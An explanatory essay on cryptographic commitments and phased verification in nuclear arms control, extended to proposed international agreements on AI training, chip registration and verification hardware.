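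State A can therefore write a declaration, hash it, and give state B only the code. Years later, A hands over the declaration, and B hashes it and compares the result with the original code. If A has changed even a comma, the codes won't match. A code used in this way is called a cryptographic commitment.

If an entry is short, B may be able to guess it. Suppose A commits to "Silo D-96", meaning that this silo is empty, and B knows the names of all 300 of A's silos. B can hash every name in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, A adds a random number to each entry before hashing it and keeps the number secret until it opens the entry, so B would have to guess both the silo and the number.

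The number has to be long enough that no computer could try every possibility, and 77 digits is enough. Ten digits would give only 10 billion possibilities for each silo, or 3 trillion in all, and a powerful graphics card could try them in minutes.

### Opening one entry

If A hashes its whole declaration as a single file, it can only open everything or nothing. A hash tree lets it open one entry at a time. With four sites, it works like this:

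1. A adds a random number to each of the four entries and hashes them, which gives codes 1, 2, 3 and 4.
2. It joins codes 1 and 2 and hashes the pair to get code 12. It does the same with codes 3 and 4 to get code 34.
3. It joins codes 12 and 34 and hashes them to get the top code, which is all that B receives.

To open the fourth entry, A gives B the entry's text and random number, plus codes 3 and 12. B hashes the entry to get code 4, joins it to code 3 to get code 34, and joins that to code 12. If the result matches the top code, the entry was in the original declaration. B learns nothing about the other three sites except two codes it can't read.

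The proof stays short even for a long list, because doubling the number of entries adds only one more code to it.

### A sealed map of North Korea

The physicist Richard Garwin suggested using such codes in arms control in 1990, for declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, applied the idea to nuclear warheads. They pointed out that a state could seal its records long before it was ready to disclose them, and later use them to prove each weapon's history.

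In 2019 Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, worked out a version for North Korea. The United States had asked for a full declaration at the beginning of talks. North Korea had reason to fear that this would give the Americans a map for an attack if the talks failed. The escrow separates committing to the declaration from disclosing it:

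1. North Korea writes a complete declaration of its nuclear and missile sites, probably 100 to 200 of them, and of what each one holds.
2. It lays a grid over the map of the country, with 151,200 points roughly a mile apart. Each point has its own place in a hash tree, where North Korea seals either a description of a site or a statement that there is none.
3. It publishes the top code. At this stage nobody else can tell how many sites are on the list or where they are.
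4. As the talks progress, it opens entries one by one. Each has two layers. The first gives the location, type and status of the site. The second, with the number of warheads and the amounts of plutonium and uranium, can stay sealed until shortly before an inspection.
5. Inspectors visit the site, compare it with the entry, and may tag what they find so that they can recognise it later.
6. The two sides repeat this until North Korea has opened the whole declaration.

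Each entry also includes a random number from an outside party. North Korea couldn't have known that number in advance, so the entry can't be older than the number. During the process, North Korea would freeze production and leave its weapons where they were, and satellites would be used to check for movement between sites. Otherwise, an entry that was accurate when written could be out of date by the time inspectors arrived.

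Inspecting the opened entries shows whether they are correct, but not whether the list is complete. To check for missing sites, the United States could name a place it suspected, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had listed a site there. If it had, inspectors would wait until that site's turn came; if not, they would carry out a special inspection to look for forbidden activity. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of such an inspection would give North Korea a reason to list everything from the start.

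These questions would need a quota. Each "yes" reveals a site ahead of schedule, so a Verifier with unlimited questions could ask about every point on the grid and map all the sites. Each question also reveals something about the Verifier's intelligence, as a request for a challenge inspection does.

The escrow mainly eases the Prover's fear of exposure. If talks collapse after inspectors have seen 30 of 150 sites, the United States has learned 30 locations instead of 150. The editors of Science & Global Security (2019), which published the design, highlight this protection. The Verifier also benefits, because the Prover can no longer adjust its declaration to fit what the Verifier has found out, as North Korea could while the Agreed Framework postponed its full account.

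The escrow does not address a state's fear that disarming will leave it weaker than its rival, but it may still lead to an earlier declaration. A 2019 plan for talks with North Korea by the Washington think tank CNAS left secure declarations of the country's nuclear inventory to a second phase, whereas a sealed declaration could be made on the first day. However, Philippe and colleagues describe a design and do not report a trial, and no state is publicly known to have sealed a real weapons declaration in this way.

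### Ten false entries in a hundred

Suppose A seals a list of 100 sites, and 10 of the entries are false because they understate the number of missiles. B picks 10 entries at random for on-site inspection, and the inspectors always recognise a false entry. The chance that B picks only true entries is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × ... × 81/91, or about 33%. B therefore has about a 67% chance of finding at least one false entry.

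The result depends heavily on how many entries are false:

| False entries among 100 | 10 opened | 20 opened | 50 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 88% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Cheating is much harder to catch when all the extra missiles are hidden at one site than when they are spread over ten. If those missiles are enough to matter, B has to open most of the list before it can feel safe.

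The entries to be opened also have to be chosen at random. If A decides the order, it can open all 90 true entries first and leave the false ones until last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that random choice would give the United States more confidence, but they expect North Korea might prefer its own order, beginning with sites the Americans already know about. That would be a reasonable way to start talks, but it would produce a long run of successful inspections that provided very little evidence about the remaining entries.

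Suppose all 100 entries are true but A has five more sites that it never listed. B can open every entry and inspect every listed site without finding anything wrong. The 67% figure applies only to false entries in the list.

To find an unlisted site, B has to inspect places that A didn't declare. Say B's satellites have picked out 30 suspicious places, and two of the five hidden sites are among them. If inspectors visit 10 of the 30 at random, they have about a 56% chance of reaching at least one of the two. They won't find the other three even if they visit all 30. B's chances depend on its intelligence as well as on how many inspections A allows.

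The sealed list does make such a visit more conclusive. A could otherwise say that it had planned to disclose the site next year, but with the list it has no excuse unless it produces an entry that matches the top code. However, A still has to let the inspectors in, which North Korea refused to do in 1993.

### Sealed lies and stolen keys

The escrow does not reveal a false entry until B opens it. If B opens 10 random entries a year and only one of the 100 is false, B will find it after about five years on average. If 10 are false, B should find the first after about 11 months. That delay may be far too long for a weapon that could quickly give A an advantage.

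The top code doesn't prove that A computed it from a declaration. A could hand over 64 random characters, and B would notice only when A failed to open an entry. B should therefore ask to see a few entries immediately, perhaps for sites it already knows.

A may also stop opening entries halfway through. B can see that A has stopped, but not why. A might be hiding a lie, be angry about sanctions, or have lost the random numbers needed to open the rest. Cryptography can't compel A to continue, so B has to hold back something A wants, as in any other phased agreement.

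Theft is a risk for the Prover, A, which has to store the full declaration and its random numbers in order to open any of it later. A spy who copies that file gets every site at once. In one respect this is worse than an ordinary leak. Governments often doubt stolen documents because they may be forgeries, but B could check this one by hashing it and comparing the result with the top code, which A supplied and can't withdraw.

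Hash functions can also become insecure over time. In 2017, after years of warnings, researchers published two different PDF files with the same code under SHA-1, an older standard. A state that could do the same with its declaration could prepare two versions and decide later which to open. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions and making new commitments if doubts arise about the old ones. New commitments help only if the state makes them before anyone can exploit the weakness.

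### Warhead passports

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system for the United States and Russia that extends the sealed list from sites to individual warheads and keeps it up to date. Each warhead has a "passport", a record of everything that happens to it. When a crew moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, its owner writes a new entry with the time, place, operation, people responsible and certain parts. The owner seals the entry and sends the code to the other country. Each entry also contains the code of the previous one for that warhead, so the owner can't change an old entry without creating a mismatch with the codes already sent.

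The owner sends a zero-knowledge proof along with the code. This is a calculation that lets the other side check that a record obeys certain rules without seeing the record. The rules might require that dates be in chronological order, or that dismantlement happen only at designated plants.

In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, a Russian train carrying a warhead from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure has to arrive within 72 to 80 hours. A blizzard delays it by a day, so Russia can't produce the usual proof. Russia marks the entry as an exception and opens the part that explains the delay. The United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

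At agreed intervals, each side can also challenge the other to open parts of chosen entries. Brown (2023), in *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*, reports that William Moon, who led the technical team, compared this to the game Battleship. The challenger can check the records against old intelligence, such as a sighting of a train, without revealing what it knows. But opening part of an entry can reveal more than the challenger asked for. If an entry shows that a warhead was under maintenance in Texas, and under the rules maintenance involves no travel, then the warhead must also have been in Texas at the previous entry.

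Neither country trusts the other's hash functions, so the system runs each entry through an American one and a Russian one and joins the two codes. The owner could then swap an entry only if both functions failed. Joining the codes doesn't protect secrecy in the same way, because a flaw that let someone read the contents from either code would expose them. Philippe and colleagues recommend special combinations that are meant to preserve secrecy as well.

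The scheme also has a single point of failure, because each country derives all the random numbers in its entries from one long-term secret key. Anyone who stole the key could reproduce those numbers and test guesses against old entries. Many fields, such as location and operation, would be easier to guess because their values come from short agreed lists. Entries that the owner had already partly opened would be the most vulnerable, because the opening reveals the codes of some neighbouring fields. A new key would protect only later entries.

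On a rented server, the working software took about 37 minutes to produce a proof and about a fortieth of a second to check it. A country that recorded 10,000 events a day would need roughly 260 such servers running around the clock, which a nuclear power could easily afford. Perry and Zhukov think a different hash function would make the proofs much faster, although it would mean giving up the two national standards.

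All the warhead data so far is invented. The team showed an early version of the system to American officials and outside experts on December 13, 2022, with 25 imaginary warheads for each country. The team based the records on unclassified documents and conversations with retired officials who had worked with the real inventory systems. Moon said at the time that experts still needed to try to defeat the system.

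Moon expected the countries to exchange codes 30 to 90 days after each event. The 2025 design instead requires a code as soon as the event occurs, which leaves the owner little time to invent a false entry.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a record obeys the rules even if the record is false. Perry and Zhukov answer that both countries need accurate databases to keep track of their own weapons, and that running a second, fake one would be risky. This argument is fairly convincing for an arsenal of thousands, but less so for a few dozen warheads that a small unit keeps without entering them in any database. Moon acknowledged that the system tracks only declared warheads.

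*Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) treats the passports as one part of a larger scheme. It considers how a country might make undeclared warheads or pass them through the monitored system. It also adds sensors on warhead-handling equipment, visits to declared sites and inspections of suspect ones. These additions would help detect cheating, but they bring back some of the intrusion that the passports were supposed to avoid.

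### Two hundred empty silos

The passports require two governments to agree on rules. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 UNIDIR report by Patton and Podvig, describes what a state could do alone. Under "demonstrative verification", the state announces a limit, publishes a procedure for proving that it complies, and relies on evidence that anyone can check, such as commercial satellite images.

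In the main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. It publishes the names and coordinates of all 300, along with 200 sealed entries that each name an empty silo. Every six months it takes a number from a public source that it doesn't control, such as a random-number service at the University of Chile. The number selects two entries for the state to open, and then one of the two silos they name. The next day a crew opens that silo on live video and leaves a distinctive marker beside it, which satellites can photograph later to confirm the location.

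Patton and Podvig estimate that it takes several hours to remove the section of a missile with the warheads and several more to remove the rest. They think one day's notice is too short for the state to do this, but a crew that had practised might manage it overnight if it was willing to risk a satellite seeing the work.

Duplicate entries are a more serious weakness. Suppose the state really has 150 missiles and only 150 empty silos. If it fills the last 50 places on its list with silos that contain missiles, each draw has a 25% chance of choosing one. It could instead list 50 of the empty silos twice. The random numbers make the two entries for the same silo look different, and every silo the state has to show will be empty.

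The procedure draws two entries to guard against this, but the chance that both name the same silo is only about 0.25%. If the state makes a new list before each demonstration, as the procedure allows, its chance of being caught this way in ten years is about 5%. If it kept the same list, observers could compare the openings over time and would be much more likely to catch it. A zero-knowledge proof of the kind Perry and Zhukov use could also solve the problem, by showing that the 200 entries name 200 different silos without revealing which.

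The printed example in the UNIDIR report uses ten-digit random numbers and cuts each code to eight characters to make it easier to read. A real list would need much longer random numbers and the full codes. With only eight characters, a state could take a few billion tries to find another silo and random number that give the same code.

Patton and Podvig also suggest two uses that involve no sealed list. A state could place heavy blocks or shipping containers in front of a warhead store, so that radar satellites could detect whether anyone had moved them. Unmoved blocks would show only that nobody had used that entrance. A state could also publish the orbits of satellites that other countries find suspicious, which would reveal where a satellite was but not what it carried.

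UNIDIR held a workshop on these ideas in May 2025. The report outlines field experiments for all three but gives no results. The most ambitious plan for the silo test is to open one of the roughly 50 empty American missile silos. A training silo or an old launch site in Kazakhstan could be used instead.

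## Phased agreements proposed for AI

An international agreement on AI might cap the size of training runs, the calculations in which developers build a model from data. It might also require states to register the specialised chips used for them, or keep AI out of certain military decisions. All of these measures are harder to check by satellite than a missile silo is. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one.

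Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could within five years if they made a serious effort. They were much less hopeful about weapons that carry AI, because a convincing inspection would probably reveal how the weapon works. Their plan for data centres requires on-site recording hardware and a neutral data centre that both sides trust, where software could examine the inspected party's records without disclosing them.

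The missing equipment is one reason to proceed in stages. Another is that the leading state doesn't want to give up its lead first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries promised to stop but the equipment to check took a year to install, China could continue in secret, catch up after about six months, and be ahead for the rest of the year before American inspectors were able to find out.

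### Tools for a gradual start

Harack and colleagues describe several tools for introducing an agreement gradually. They don't try to work out how large the steps should be, which they call a challenging problem.

A state could begin by exempting a few sites or computing jobs from some kinds of scrutiny, under a limit that tightens over time. Even an exemption reveals information, however. If a state exempts a tenth of its chips, a rival can guess roughly how much of that state's computing its armed forces use.

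The inspectors could also change over time, with a neutral body carrying out the first inspections and the other state's own inspectors gradually taking over. To ease the handover, the new inspectors' reports could at first stay sealed for a fixed time, and this delay could shrink until the other state read them immediately. Harack and colleagues allow for the opposite order too, since no suitable international body may exist when the agreement begins. Even neutral inspectors wouldn't remove the fear of spying, because the United States used UNSCOM, a UN inspection body, to spy on Iraq.

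The same shrinking delay could apply to a state's own sealed declarations. In this invented schedule, a state uses all three tools together:

| Year | Exempt sites | Who inspects | Delay before the other state can read the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Neutral body | 12 months |
| 2 | 5 | Neutral body and other state | 6 months |
| 3 | 2 | Mostly other state | 1 month |
| 4 | 0 | Other state | None |

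A state that trains a forbidden model in the first year can expect to go undetected for at least 12 months, while in the fourth year the other side might know within days. The best time to cheat is therefore at the beginning. Early cheating does limited harm in missile cuts but could do much more with AI, because a state can use a finished model immediately, including to help build the next one. One way to reduce the risk would be to start with short verification delays at the largest data centres and allow long ones only at small sites.

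Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a small number of key data centres verifiable in about a year, to a standard that governments might accept. Stronger systems covering more of the world's chips would take one to three years of intense work. These are informed guesses about a new kind of engineering project. The plan depends on the neutral data centre, and they say it isn't yet clear that anyone can build one. The United States and Russia both took far longer than planned to destroy their chemical weapons, even though they already knew how to build incinerators.

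### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty, from November 2025, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban would restrict developers immediately, because by their figures training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum. States could keep using the models they already had.

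An appendix sketches how the world might get there. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario and say that they aren't recommending it.

1. **First transparency measures.** The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They give up certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Both countries start tracking chips, publish a little of what they find, and begin research on verification.
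2. **Better communication.** Senior officials get secure channels to each other. Once a year, each government confidentially describes its most consequential AI systems, including what they can do, what hardware they use and where the data centres are. Each also gives notice before very large training runs and launches.
3. **Negotiating limits.** The two countries negotiate the training ban and the rules on chips and research, and test ways of checking how chips are used. Other countries make safety commitments of their own.
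4. **The treaty.** The full agreement takes effect.
5. **Research.** Governments use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and how to cope with the economic and political upheaval it might cause.
6. **Superintelligence.** The world puts the solutions into practice and builds it.

None of the stages has a date, and the first three do not limit training. Almost every binding duty begins in stage four, so the phasing applies much more to preparations for a treaty than to the treaty itself. START I, by contrast, set a binding ceiling for each of its three phases.

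The last stage ends the ban, which is unusual for arms control. As that stage approached, each government would have reason to prepare to be first, and cooperation could start to break down, as it can in a treaty with a known expiry date. The sketch keeps the joint safety bodies in place through stage six, but this would help only if neither government thought it could win by leaving them.

### Day 1, Day 10, Day 100

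Stage four has a timetable for one task, locating the chips. The draft counts them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and the largest clusters come first. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must eventually register it.

| Smallest cluster in the group | Deadline for registration | Time that cluster needs for a banned training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
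| 1,000 chips | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 chips | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 chips | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines apply Nitze's idea of timely detection. Each falls shortly before the smallest cluster in its group could finish a banned run, except the last, which nearly coincides with that point.

The Day 10 deadline works less well for larger clusters in the same group. A cluster of 9,000 chips also has until Day 10, but it could complete a banned training run in about 31 hours. In ten days it could do nearly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, about twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. That is a modest gain, and the loophole closes after ten days.

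Unregistered chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 working together could complete a banned training run in under three hours. At a single site, those chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If they were split into a hundred separate groups of 1,000, each group would draw less than one megawatt and could still finish a banned run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on sales records, inspections and informants to find groups that small, rather than on power monitoring.

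The draft requires a state to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, compared with up to 108 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and lets officials search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. It seems that either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, which no state can do alone under the Convention. Each country's intelligence services would still monitor the other country, but this wouldn't give them access to the inside of buildings.

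### Starting with an incomplete system

Baker, drawing on the history of nuclear inspections in a 2023 study, would start inspecting earlier and accept gaps in the first system. He suggests a narrow set of rules on very large training runs, which inspectors could check through mechanisms in the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of each chip's activity. He says the first agreement should include flexible powers and methods that work at a larger scale, so that governments can close the gaps quickly once they have the political will.

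The nuclear systems grew in roughly this way. The IAEA's first inspection rules covered only research reactors. By the end of the 1960s they covered all facilities a state declared, and in the 1990s many states also accepted inspections to look for undeclared ones. In the early years, governments would have considered an unannounced visit an intolerable breach of sovereignty. The superpowers also tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles, under the INF Treaty, before allowing them for the long-range missiles they cared about more.

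The history is also a warning, because Iraq exploited the gap in the older system by running its secret bomb programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The Additional Protocol came only in 1997. The IAEA made some improvements quickly because it found it already had powers it hadn't been using, such as taking environmental samples. Changes that each country had to ratify took years longer, and some countries still haven't accepted them.

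For AI, this suggests putting broad powers into the first treaty even if inspectors use few of them at first. Scher and colleagues' draft partly does this. Its technical body could change definitions and methods unless the Executive Council objected, and the Council could amend the treaty without a vote by the other members. States may be reluctant to accept powers whose future use they can't foresee. Flexible rules can also become weaker, which worried the negotiators of the IAEA's agreements.

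Baker's approach has better historical support than MIRI's path, because inspectors learn by working at real sites and governments get used to them. But nuclear inspectors were lucky to have enough time. According to Baker, governments discovered or abandoned every bomb programme that exploited the gap in verification before it produced a weapon. A secret training run might take only weeks, and an incomplete verification system could meanwhile leave everyone believing that nothing was wrong.

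### Who is exposed first

In MIRI's second stage, each country tells the other where its important data centres are and what its most powerful systems can do, before either has accepted any limit on training. If the talks then collapse, neither can take the information back. The Soviet Union had the same difficulty with the Baruch Plan.

Site locations are probably the least sensitive information, because a site with more than 10,000 chips is large, hot and visible to satellites. Baker notes that the superpowers disclosed the locations of their nuclear missile bases. A description of what a military system can do is much more sensitive, and it would make sense to seal it until the limits take effect.

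Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI hardware away from weapons laboratories and similar sites. An inspector learns little by walking past a rack of chips, but may learn a lot by crossing a missile factory to reach it. Governments can do this now, without any agreement, and choosing a different site for a new data centre is far cheaper than moving one later.

### What an exemption could hide

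Suppose a state owns a million H100-equivalents and exempts 1% of them for its armed forces. By Scher and colleagues' figures, those 10,000 chips could complete a banned training run in a little over a day. The limit would have to be about 32 chips to keep an exempt cluster from finishing one within a year, and so few chips would be useless to most armies.

An exemption from all scrutiny is therefore dangerous even when it looks small. A narrower exemption could keep the armed forces' data secret but still let the other side check that the exempt computers weren't training a large model. Scher and colleagues mention devices that restrict how fast data can move in and out of a facility. These could make it harder to train one model across many exempt sites. They would not prevent training at a single site large enough to do it alone, and Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic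 assumption that developers will learn to spread training over many locations with little loss of efficiency.

Harack and colleagues think that, with the right hardware, a military could eventually prove it was following the rules without revealing anything else, even the location of its computers. Until that hardware exists, exempting the armed forces means the other side must trust the organisations it trusts least. France's secret stocks of chemical weapons would have posed the same problem.

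### Racing through the early stages

A delayed start gives both sides time to race. The draft treaty bans new training above the limit but leaves existing models in use, so whoever has the best model when the treaty takes effect keeps it. If that is two years away, each government can use the time to improve its permanent position with extra training runs. The government that is behind has a further reason to hurry, or to refuse the treaty, because a freeze would keep it behind. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal of 1964 partly for that reason.

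Delaying a limit on computing also weakens it, because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computing. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, for example, a limit that took effect in three years would allow models as capable as those built with eight times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues expect this problem and would let the treaty's officials lower the limit.

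A temporary limit in the first stage would help with both problems. It could apply only to the largest training runs and be verified with existing tools, such as satellites, electricity records and chip sales. Harack and colleagues consider rough measures of a country's total computing power to be fairly mature. The check would be weak, since total computing power doesn't show what the chips are being used for. But the two governments would risk only a few months' restraint on a few projects, which is about right for a first step between rivals.

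### Faster, or no limits at all

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that controlling AI requires time more than chips, energy or money, and that the United States and China should start creating that time at the summit. Scher and colleagues add that verification may get harder with every year of delay. Only a few companies can now make the most advanced chips, so the chips can be tracked from the factory. More factories, more smuggling and better training methods would all make tracking less useful.

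This is a strong argument for starting to count chips now, which costs little and commits nobody to a limit, but a weaker one for a full training ban before inspectors can check it. If one government obeyed such a ban and the other didn't, the one that broke it would gain the time.

Other analysts would stop at confidence-building measures that impose no limits, such as hotlines and exchanges of information. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would work on safety at home, as modest and pragmatic. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He wants a narrow dialogue and the strictest possible controls on chip exports until China changes its position.

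A hotline works even between governments that distrust each other. It reveals very little, and neither side gains much by cheating on it. But it does not stop a race, because a country can promptly warn its rival about every accident and still build without limits. McGuire's export controls would slow only one side. They might give the United States something to trade away later in small steps, as the frozen money did with Iran, but they also give China reason to suspect that any limit on AI is meant to keep it behind.

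### Washington and Beijing

China announced a dialogue on AI safety as a formal result of the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no matching statement and warned that the talks would be vulnerable to worries about intent, access, verification and relative advantage.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". The White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither includes verification.

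It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. In a speech that month, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the United States had established the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. The report, from Russian state media, does not mention any session.

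Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military actions on its own. The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

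The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China had objected. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

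These steps amount to parts of the first two stages of MIRI's path. The leaders have made a promise about military AI, though they describe it differently, and officials are to have a communication channel. Neither government has agreed to disclose its most powerful systems or to give notice of large training runs. Such notice would be a natural next step, since the superpowers kept notifying each other of missile launches long after they had stopped agreeing on much else.

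Researchers from both countries are already discussing what might come later. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, twelve Chinese and Western experts examine how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that another country can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They compare methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, much as the INF Treaty's inspectors needed an X-ray scanner that both sides accepted. They caution that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of officials and companies.

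## Delayed checks on AI training and military AI

Inspectors can count the remains of a scrapped missile months later, but a finished calculation leaves only the files its owner chooses to keep. The chips look the same whether they were used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions. A late check on AI therefore needs records that the computers produce as they run and that the owner can't rewrite afterwards.

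Shavit proposed such records for training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough information to explain how each snapshot was produced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites Shavit for a further step, in which the Verifier re-runs some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the declared data and code don't turn one snapshot into the next, part of the declaration is wrong.

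### From the training run to the verdict

Harack and colleagues combine this idea with sealed declarations. For a training run, their scheme works roughly like this:

1. The Prover writes a training plan that sets out the data, the code and the settings.
2. During the run, equipment in the Prover's data centre sends the Verifier a stream of commitments, the short codes that fix a record without revealing it. The Prover keeps the records themselves.
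3. At the agreed time, the Prover sends the encrypted records to a neutral data centre. Computers there recompute the codes and confirm that the records are the original ones.
4. Software tests the records against the agreement's rules. The Verifier supplies the tests and keeps some of their content secret, so that the Prover can't prepare a model to pass them.
5. Both sides learn the verdict, and the neutral data centre deletes the records.

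As with a sealed list of sites, the Verifier can test a random sample of the records instead of all of them.

The Prover, in turn, worries that a secret test might be a program for copying its model. Harack and colleagues would let each side read the other's code before it runs, and use further software to examine the parts that have to stay hidden. If that fails, a human assessor could look at the records and report only yes or no. But nobody can wipe the assessor's memory, so in the most sensitive cases the assessor might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable except as a last resort.

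The neutral data centre is the hardest part to build. Both states would control who and what goes in, and either might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers if someone attacked the building. Cutting the site off from the internet would make theft harder, but both states also want to monitor it continuously, which requires some signals to leave the site. A successful theft could be far worse than a leak from an ordinary inspection, because the building might hold several countries' most valuable models.

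### What exists today

| Part of the scheme | State of development |
|---|---|
| Commitments | In everyday use |
| Chips that can certify which code they ran | On sale, but unproven against a state that has the chip in its hands |
| Recorders on network cables | A design and a software simulation |
| Exact re-running of AI calculations | Possible on identical hardware with identical settings, harder otherwise |
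| Automatic tests for banned training | Early research |
| Neutral data centre | No known example |

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods for AI still needed years of development. They added, correctly, that giving inspectors more access could often make up for missing technology. However, states fear giving inspectors that access.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) later gave a much more specific design for the network recorder, as a gateway that all traffic in and out of a data centre would pass through. The gateway would compute a code for each batch of data and send only the codes to the Verifier. The Prover would store the data and produce any batch that the Verifier later challenged.

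Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the Prover a copy of everything sent to the Verifier, so the Prover can confirm that only codes are leaving. The gateway also puts random values in the parts of each message where the Prover could hide data, such as session numbers. For these values, each side seals a random number, both sides open them, and the gateway combines the two, so that neither side can control the result.

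Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching a Prover that has falsified 0.1% of its records. At a large data centre, 0.1% of the records can cover more computing than a banned training run needs. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and each record covers an equal share of a year's work. By Scher and colleagues' figures for the MIRI draft treaty, a banned training run takes 100 of those chips about 117 days, or 0.03% of the site's yearly capacity. The 3,200 challenges would catch that run about 64% of the time. The Verifier would need about 9,300 challenges to reach 95%, or about 93,000 at a site ten times larger.

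Another approach is to account for every chip's time. Scher and Thiergart describe a register of what each chip did, which the Verifier checks until too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. Breakdowns make this difficult. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues use, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 48 a day. If each was out of service for a day, a cheater could keep 48 working chips listed as broken at all times and use them to finish a banned run in about eight months. The Verifier would need separate evidence that chips listed as broken were switched off.

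The gateway also can't stop all leaks. When the Verifier re-runs an AI model's answers, small rounding differences can change a few words, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches. A cheat could use those mismatches to send hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that they could carry about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, with every chip fully busy and the cheat in control of all the answers. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and several AI developers have made progress on that.

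Nobody has reported a hardware test of the gateway. A simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre often carries 100,000. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans up traffic at that higher speed, so engineering work could probably close the gap. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would reveal nothing about data centres that the Prover hadn't declared. In a declared data centre, it would make it harder to get the results of a banned calculation out, but it would not stop the calculation.

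### Eightfold in a year

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. If that continued, models would improve by these amounts while a Verifier waited:

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 times |
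| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times |

During a one-year delay, models would therefore go from being able to do an hour's work to being able to do a full working day's. Five years at the same rate would multiply the length of the work by more than 32,000, which is a good reason not to extend the trend that far.

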